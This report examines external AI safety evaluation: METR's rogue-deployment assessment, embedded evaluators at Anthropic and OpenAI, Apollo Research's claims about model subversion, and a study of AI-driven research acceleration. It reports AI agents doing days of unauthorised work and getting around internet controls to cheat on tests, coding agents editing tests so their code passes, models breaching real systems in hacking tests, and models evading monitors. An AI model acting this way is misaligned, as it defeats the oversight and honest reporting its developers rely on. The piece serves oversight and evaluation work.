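METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

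This kind of conclusion is more useful than what a release test can provide because it covers unreleased models and accounts for the company's safeguards. A company's agents may share monitoring and computers, so it makes sense to assess them together. METR considers periodic assessments of companies much more promising for judging misalignment risk than the usual assessment of one model at its release. However, "plausibly" reflects METR's judgement rather than a measured probability, and much of the evidence came from companies that could have withdrawn without public notice.

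The OpenAI incident four months later was broadly consistent with METR's warning. The agents spent days on activities that nobody had authorised, and OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening. The incident doesn't neatly fit the definition of a rogue deployment, though, because OpenAI's staff had started the tests in which the agents were running.

The incident also shows the main weakness of assessments at set intervals. OpenAI began training the models involved in that research project after METR's assessment window had closed, and METR tentatively planned its next assessment for late 2026. OpenAI had trained the model behind the incident, seen it misbehave and quarantined its weights before that next assessment was due.

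A company could schedule assessments more often or add one when certain events occur. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead recommends continuous assessment, with a public report at least every quarter and targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. It treats periodic reviews as a temporary substitute where continuous work is not yet feasible. In practice, continuous assessment would mean embedding a team in the company.

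### Why keep a test at release?

In its January 2025 argument, METR still called testing before release probably necessary and said it could prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks.

Before a release, a company has to decide whether to go ahead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how the results of risk evaluation feed into this decision, which can also be a choice between a full release and a gradual or restricted one. A worrying result halfway through training doesn't force a decision, so the company can easily put off dealing with it. Outsiders can also see whether a model has been released, but they may never hear that a company has given it to more of its staff. This makes release a practical point at which to regulate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually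 require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before they authorise a high-risk model.

Misuse by the public also begins at release, and tests for it depend on details the company may not settle until late. An evaluator can study a model's knowledge of biology during training, but can't test the final filters until they exist. Testing just before release matters even more for a model with open weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, because the company can't recall the weights once they are public.

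Continuous assessment also takes up the time of outside evaluators and company staff all year, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that it may slow or displace other work. Standard contracts and a dedicated company liaison could reduce this burden but not remove it. Few organisations can do rigorous assessments, so a team that spends a year at one company is not available to test the models of several others. For a developer whose models are well behind the best ones, a test before each release may be a reasonable use of limited time.

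Still, a bad result so close to launch is hard to act on. Keeping a round of testing at release is a good idea, but it works better if the evaluator has already seen the model.

### What could be tested, and when

Apollo Research thinks a company should be able to support four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would have detected any reasoning about it. Testing the final checkpoint can help support the second claim, but the other three require evidence from training and internal use.

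Evaluators could run some tests in response to events rather than on set dates. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests testing when a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training. It also suggests retesting after a major update, after the company adds a tool such as web search, or when outside research lets users get more out of an existing model. Evaluators have already taken small steps in this direction. For GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Apollo compared a representative final checkpoint with earlier ones.

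The timeline below follows an imaginary model that a company releases in August. The dates are invented, and real stages often overlap.

| When | Stage | What an outsider could test | What a bad result could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | Planning | The company's forecast of the model's abilities, and whether its security could protect such a model | Whether to train the model at all |
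| January to March | Initial training | Early checkpoints on general benchmarks, with dangerous-capability tests if the model beats the previous best | How closely the company guards the weights, and whether it continues |
| April and May | Post-training | Intermediate checkpoints, training data and rewards, and the company's record of its corrections | The data and rewards, or the checkpoint from which training continues |
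| Early June | Just before wide internal use | Dangerous capabilities, and the permissions, isolation and monitoring of internal agents | Which staff and agents get access, and to which systems |
| June and July | Internal use | Incidents, patterns of use and the company's response to alarms, perhaps as part of an entity-based assessment | Permissions and monitoring, or whether internal use continues |
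| Late July | Just before release | The final checkpoint with and without safeguards, compared with earlier checkpoints | The filters, the launch date and who gets access |
| From August | Public use | The model again after a major update, a new tool or a new method of getting more out of it | Filters and access, unless the weights are public |
| After withdrawal | Storage | The security of the weights | Where the company stores them, or whether it keeps them |

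## What do embedded evaluators do, and what have labs agreed to?

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company because most of the evidence about training and internal use is on the company's own computers or known to its staff. The first placements were short, and included three weeks at Anthropic, which METR (2026) describes, and a later three weeks at OpenAI. In these placements, the evaluators looked for ways around the companies' monitoring of their own agents. In autumn 2026, both companies agreed to admit whole teams for longer periods.

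### Working inside the company

The company and the evaluator first agree on a scope, meaning which models, records and staff the evaluator can access and for how long. The company may also vet the people it lets in. For example, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team in advance, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Vetting is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could also use it to keep out a known critic.

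The team then works on the company's premises and machines. Anthropic has given METR's staff equipment and desks. OpenAI will lend Transluce devices and a temporary workspace, and pay for the computing power. Working on company machines keeps weights and transcripts within the company's security system. It also lets the evaluator use the search tools and dashboards that company staff already have, instead of building its own. But the company can log everything the evaluator opens, so it may be able to work out what the evaluator suspects.

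OpenAI offers its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with the people responsible.

All this access is most useful when an evaluator can move quickly from one kind of evidence to another. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a company's monitors catch coding agents that tamper with tests. The work might go like this:

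1. The evaluator searches the monitoring records and finds three transcripts in which an agent edited a test so that its code would pass.
2. It searches transcripts that the monitors did not flag and finds 40 more cases, so the monitors are missing most of them.
3. It opens the training environment that the agent's behaviour resembles, and sees that the grader rewarded the model for passing the edited tests.
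4. It asks the engineer who built the environment, who explains that the team fixed the grader halfway through training.
5. It runs the same tasks on checkpoints from before and after the fix, to see whether the model lost the habit.

An outside reviewer could in principle request each of these items, but would have to know that the environment existed, wait for the company to send the records, and trust the company's selection. The embedded evaluator can also stop after the second step and follow a different lead if the missed cases look more worrying than expected.

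Embedded evaluators can also talk to employees more often and less formally than a visiting reviewer. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." A casual remark is weak evidence by itself, so the evaluator still has to confirm it with records or experiments.

Embedded evaluators also need some freedom to choose their questions. They may be free to investigate anything within the agreed scope, and some may also be able to widen that scope when they find something. In its work on an OpenAI training run, METR will set its own priorities within the agreed scope and revise its searches and experiments as it learns more. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.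 That gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, but Transluce still can't examine anything OpenAI refuses to share.

An embedded team can study the company as well as its models. In its announcement about Accenture, Anthropic says evaluators can assess how a company operates, check that it is keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. For instance, if a company has promised to monitor all its internal agents, an evaluator can compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored ones to look for unmonitored agents, which tests of the model itself would not reveal.

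Evaluators need more than access to produce good results. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, made this point at a conference on the day Anthropic announced METR's access. According to EconoTimes, she said that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they examine, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Comparison could be especially hard for embedded work, because each team designs its investigation around one company's private systems. Another team may be unable to repeat it, and a similar investigation at another company may have to use quite different records.

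### The September pledges and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to place evaluators inside the company with ongoing, employee-like access. He made the promise in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step.

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Details of the Hugging Face incident had recently become public, and NPR describes widespread public concern about catastrophic risks from AI at the time. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose companies include xAI, also backed Amodei's September call to slow down. Backing that call is a much vaguer commitment than offering evaluators employee-like access.

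By the end of the month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described frontier AI companies as having committed to employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo welcomed the commitment but thought its value would depend on how companies carried it out. It warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked the access or resources they needed, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions. Public attention has mostly gone to access. The weight companies give to findings is harder for outsiders to judge, because a company can give an evaluator every document it asks for and still ignore the report.

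The companies had not agreed on what "employee-like" meant. Employees of the same company can have very different access. A risk assessor may be able to read training transcripts that a salesperson can't open, but still not know the details of a new training method. It is more useful to compare an evaluator's access with that of the company's own risk assessors, because both answer many of the same questions. If the assessors need a record to judge whether a model is safe, an outsider checking their judgement probably needs it too.

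OpenAI set out its own expectations for outside assessors on 22 September, naming four areas for them to work on and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is common practice for security flaws, since publishing a flaw early can help attackers.

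The two companies also made a commitment through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That is much weaker than what Amodei and Altman had committed to, because on Anthropic's description a company could comply by hiring an outside firm to review its reports, without letting anyone work in its offices or read its internal records. The difference became important in November, when OpenAI presented its new programme as a way of meeting the accord.

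### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes, the team's six members can use much the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, though certain kinds of sensitive information may be redacted.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. That is ambitious for six people at a company with far more staff. They can't follow every training run, so they have to choose what to examine. Unlike a reviewer, they can base that choice on what they find themselves, not only on what Anthropic thought to send them.

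Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The daily work is fairly similar, since both kinds of examiner get to know an institution over time by reading its records and talking to its staff. The legal position is much less similar, because bank examiners work for a regulator and a bank cannot remove them for asking questions it dislikes, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

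Anthropic has two other evaluators. SecureBio brings expertise in biological risks, which METR does not specialise in. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead Accenture's work, which will include testing models and safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic says Accenture will also contribute knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge should help most with the risks of released products, and less with agents that do research inside Anthropic, because few of Accenture's clients will have experience with such agents.

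The October announcement describes only METR's team as having started to receive employee-like access. In September, Anthropic said that many details of embedded evaluation were still unsettled, and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that funding is also unsettled, since Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

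### Four teams at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose teams it calls embedded assessors. OpenAI bases each team's access on what it thinks that team's assessment needs, whereas METR's access at Anthropic is based on the access the company's risk assessors have. The table compares the four teams with METR's team at Anthropic.

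| Team | People and time | Scope | Main limits | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can redact material in preset sensitive categories | The public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints and data; pre-approved staff | The public, through two reports |
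| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of interpretability researchers | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using the models' internals | The work centres on OpenAI's own research needs | OpenAI's researchers, with some findings for the public |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misaligned behaviour in one training run, then the quality of OpenAI's monitors | The first phase covers only the largest reinforcement learning run | The public, under the programme's general aim |
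| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, from early December 2026 | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected tests and a handful of models; no publication about internal-only models | The public, with a full version for a board committee |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can sample relevant checkpoints, read what the model did during training and testing, and see the records from misalignment monitors. METR said in June that an ordinary pre-release test could not distinguish a better-behaved model from one that had learned to avoid detection. These records should help METR make that distinction for this run, but they won't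 show whether a smaller run led to the same misbehaviour in another model.

OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, which would test the monitors. If METR finds misbehaviour in the training run that the monitors did not flag, it could use those real examples in the second assessment, where they would be more convincing than attacks a researcher has invented.

Transluce will examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. A subtly deceptive model could get a perfect score on a deception test that catches only obvious lies. To look for such weaknesses, Transluce will have access to selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, documents from OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), and a handful of models with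 their raw chains of thought. It can also run some of its own tests on those models and compare the results.

At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce cannot publish results about it. This is a serious limit because the model behind most of the Hugging Face incident was also one that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a more complete assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

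Goodfire has a different role from the other three. It will use its own platform to analyse the models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, though it may still be very useful. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is closer to supplementation than verification, so it doesn't count as an outside check on OpenAI's claims unless Goodfire publishes findings that can serve as one.

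OpenAI has also set up a way to handle disagreements. Transluce would first take a dispute about access to its contact at the company, and could then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee. This gives evaluators someone to appeal to besides the team they are examining, but the committee is still part of the OpenAI organisation.

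### Apollo Research's claim-based design

Apollo Research wants embedded evaluations to start from the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or refute. It bases many of its principles on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. In a financial audit, for example, the company makes a statement about its finances, and the auditor checks whether the records support it, rather than searching them for anything interesting.

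Under this design, the developer first commits to a claim specific enough to be disproved. The evaluator decides what evidence would count against the claim, asks for the access needed to look for it, and reports whether the claim held up. If the developer withholds something the evaluator needs, the evaluator can report that it could not assess that part of the claim. Readers then learn what the evaluator examined, which is often unclear from a general report that it "found no serious problems".

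In the pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research will apply this design to its four claims about subversion, each of which calls for different evidence.

- **Training did not incentivise subversion.** Apollo can look for cases where the model got a reward for deceiving a grader or avoiding oversight. A few clear cases would be strong evidence against the claim. Supporting it is harder, because a large training run contains too many episodes for anyone to read.
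- **Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.** Apollo can run its own tests and check how hard OpenAI's testers tried. Evaluation awareness is the main difficulty.
- **Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** Apollo can search records of real work for attempts. A single confirmed attempt would refute the claim. An empty search would mean much less if some agents were running without any monitoring.
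- **Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** Apollo could insert examples of subversive reasoning into transcripts and see whether OpenAI's monitors flag them. It would also need to know whether real subversive reasoning would be as easy to read as the examples.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because the absence of alarms during internal use is weak evidence if the monitors can't recognise subversive reasoning. Apollo therefore has to test the monitors before it can rely heavily on that record.

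The result will also depend on what counts as subversion, which is defined to include undermining control mechanisms. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents got around internet controls, mostly to cheat on test questions. This might count as subversion because they defeated a control mechanism, or it might not, because their evident goal was a better score rather than escaping control as such. It also happened during testing rather than ordinary internal use. OpenAI and Apollo could agree on the facts of such a case and still disagree about whether it refutes the third claim.

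Apollo Research wrote in its October proposal that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but the claim in the pilot is that it would be "detectable". A company could satisfy the weaker wording if someone who read the right transcript would understand the reasoning, even if no monitor ever did. The change may just be loose drafting, since OpenAI also describes Apollo as assessing whether its safeguards would detect covert behaviour. But Apollo's final report will be much more informative if it covers whether the reasoning would be detected.

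The pilot has two stages. For the first, OpenAI has agreed to provide selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant data and test results, and records of how it intervened in training. Apollo will also get access to monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and to researchers who can explain the context. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

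A claim-based design has the weakness that nobody has to look at a risk that no claim mentions. The four claims concern scheming, so the pilot could support all of them and still leave open whether a thief could steal OpenAI's weights or a criminal could misuse its products. METR faced a similar problem when it reviewed reports whose scope the developer had chosen. But the pilot's claims come from Apollo, which makes it harder for OpenAI to avoid an awkward question about scheming by choosing an easier claim.

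### Does OpenAI's pilot meet Altman's pledge?

The pilot gives evaluators more than they had before, but several people in AI safety think it is much less than Altman promised. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

The rules also restrict conversations. Apollo can speak freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved, but if anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a routine question may not mind, but someone who thinks a manager ignored a warning probably will, and may be the person an evaluator most needs to hear from. For example, more than one employee knew something about OpenAI's failure to pass on early signs of the Hugging Face incident.

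Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken, and an offhand remark shouldn't appear in a report as the company's position. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Some of the criticism comes from the assessors themselves. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access, though it would see information that external evaluators generally do not. Apollo had argued in September for access equivalent to an employee's, and later said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according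 to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

If Meinke's description is right, the narrow scope of the evidence is a bigger problem than the missing Slack account. Evidence from one part of one training run could show very little about three of Apollo's four claims, which concern evaluations, internal use and monitoring. It would also be incomplete evidence for the first claim, because a model could learn subversion in a part of training that Apollo never saw.

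OpenAI gives a different account. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they have learned informally.

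There are good arguments for starting with a limited scope. An evaluator with wide access could accidentally leak secrets, and OpenAI has not worked with four embedded teams at once before. Six people with four months may also get a clearer answer from a narrow project than from trying to understand an entire company. The plan for Transluce to return with broader access in 2027 is some evidence that OpenAI intends to expand the scope.

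These are arguments for a smaller pilot, but the critics are right that it falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised, on any ordinary reading of that phrase. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners for valuable investigations, but should also make clear that it has not met the pledge. He notes that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's September statement, and worries that the company is retreating from the stronger commitment. OpenAI may well have complied with the accord, whose terms are much weaker.

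Apollo Research and Transluce could have protected their reputations by refusing these terms, but they would have learned nothing from OpenAI's records and the public would have received no report. By accepting, they risk making a narrow assessment look like a broad one. Apollo calls its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Its complaints in December suggest that this right has some practical value, because the public learned about the narrower scope during the pilot, when OpenAI could still change it.

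### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

No other leading American developer appears to have announced an embedded evaluator as of early December 2026.

Google and Meta have come closest, by giving METR access to internal models for its Frontier Risk Report in early 2026. This was several months before the September pledges, and at the time they did as much as Anthropic and OpenAI to open their internal systems to outside scrutiny. But the exercise covered only four weeks, and neither company is known to have since given an outside team ongoing access to its offices and tools.

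Microsoft and xAI did not take part in METR's exercise, and neither has disclosed a comparable arrangement. They may have private agreements with evaluators, but agreements the public doesn't know about can't reassure it. Musk supported Amodei's September call, but xAI so far has no public programme like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

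## What did deeper access show that the company's own report did not?

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published on 14 August. METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report when reviewing the section on misalignment, but they had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and researchers for the section on automated research.

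The report covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July, including two it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the stronger of the two, "Model 2", as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests were no longer adequate for the newer models.

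### The misalignment section

Anthropic divides the risk of catastrophic misalignment into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It breaks each part down in the same way:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

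The total risk is by definition the sum of the three parts, so a critic has to dispute Anthropic's inputs, which are mostly verbal estimates. For example, Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

Mowshowitz found a problem with the second of these estimates by reading the public text. If a model is misaligned across many situations and Anthropic doesn't know it, Anthropic's detection methods have already failed. The estimate for the safeguards has to assume that failure, so it should be more pessimistic than one based on how well the safeguards usually work.

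Much of the argument also depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning that monitors can't read. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be wrong about this, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Partly because of this uncertainty, it chose a rating of "low", although its claims alone would have supported "very low".

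Other claims are much harder to check from the text. Anthropic argues that its training processes probably did not produce hidden pervasive misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably catch a model that repeatedly planned sabotage. Checking either claim would require training records and monitoring data.

METR published its review of this section on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight" and say it was based solely on the internal report. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its plans for independent evaluators, and did not have the access described in that announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not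 change any conclusions.

A reviewer who sees only a company's finished report can't find records that the company overlooked. Of the four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic found three in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might not have noticed the fourth incident if it hadn't had to prepare the records for an outsider.

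### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

On 5 November, METR published its review of the automated-research section alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models, and by how much.

The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI. Anthropic also shared measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

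METR got more access than it had expected, but there were limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

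The study began two months before Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. The study is therefore an early example of what deeper access can produce rather than a full trial of the newer arrangement.

### How METR measured the pace of progress

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years, because early models get nearly every question wrong and later ones get nearly all of them right.

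According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a common form of the method, a model with capability *C* has the following chance of success on a task with difficulty *D*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* determines how sharply success rises with capability. A model has a 50% chance of succeeding when its capability equals the task's difficulty. Because every task is on the same scale, the method can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

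To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores by date and fits one straight line to the earlier period and another to the later one. Dividing the later slope by the earlier one gives the change in speed. In an invented example, if scores rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year in the later one, progress would be 1.9 times as fast.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic had progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

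METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models that never had a public launch. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. These models also made a lasting change in pace more plausible, whereas public data had left open the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace.

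The confidence interval covers possible error in each model's score, but not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Nobody can directly observe how much harder one very hard task is than another, and if the analysis spaces the hardest tasks further apart, the newest models seem to have improved more. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so they provide less information about the newest models.

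Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make a return to normal progress look like acceleration.

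The benchmark results are therefore fairly weak evidence for any exact figure, and an estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Most of the METR team still judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They relied partly on internal evidence that Anthropic removed from the publication. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

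According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it somewhat less likely that they read their own expectations into ambiguous data. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex work.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

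Models could improve faster because a company uses more computing power, hires more people or finds better methods. Internal records helped METR narrow down the cause. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other non-AI factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

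The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The interviews helped explain how AI could speed up research, but fifteen are not enough to establish how much it did.

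In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model sped up their work by about 12 times on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times faster, because many experiments fail and researchers still have to wait for training runs.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers a rough way to reconcile the two numbers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. The paper treats progress as the sum of contributions from more training compute and better methods. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and the contribution from compute stays the same, the contribution from better methods has to triple for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

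Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are similarly important, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour when experimental compute stays the same. Tripling the rate would then take nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a range of about four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because researchers find the easier improvements first.

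Cotra's result is close to the employees' estimate of 12, but the agreement is weak support for either number, because her result depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour and people often misjudge their own productivity. The calculation is more useful for showing that doubling overall progress could require individual researchers to work very much faster.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Some researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

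### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as an early warning. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

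In its public Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That wording influenced press coverage. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

The private version was much less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

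The public statement could still be literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But with this much uncertainty, the difference is almost meaningless, and a reader of the public version could easily have thought Anthropic was well below its threshold.

METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. This is understandable given the private estimate, since the true rate could well have been above two, and the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed.

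AI's share of the speedup is less clear. If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. This figure combines two uncertain estimates from October, so it doesn't establish what was true in July. Still, the answer may depend on whether AI has to cause the whole doubling or only most of it.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger is serious. A company can develop models twice as fast while people still choose the research direction and supervise the important steps. But the faster pace leaves less time to improve safeguards before the next model.

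### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He also defended the decision to withhold commercially sensitive evidence.

Anthropic changed its official position within days. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra noted later that week, on 6 November. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

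Anthropic agreed that the threshold now applied but did not accept METR's suggestion that the company might have crossed it by July. METR's study may have influenced the decision, but before the study came out, Anthropic had already told investors that the threshold was close.

### What the extra access added

METR found the most striking discrepancy, between the public wording and the private estimate, in the private version of the Risk Report. Finding it did not require eleven weeks inside the company, because Anthropic could have given a reviewer that version without sharing anything else.

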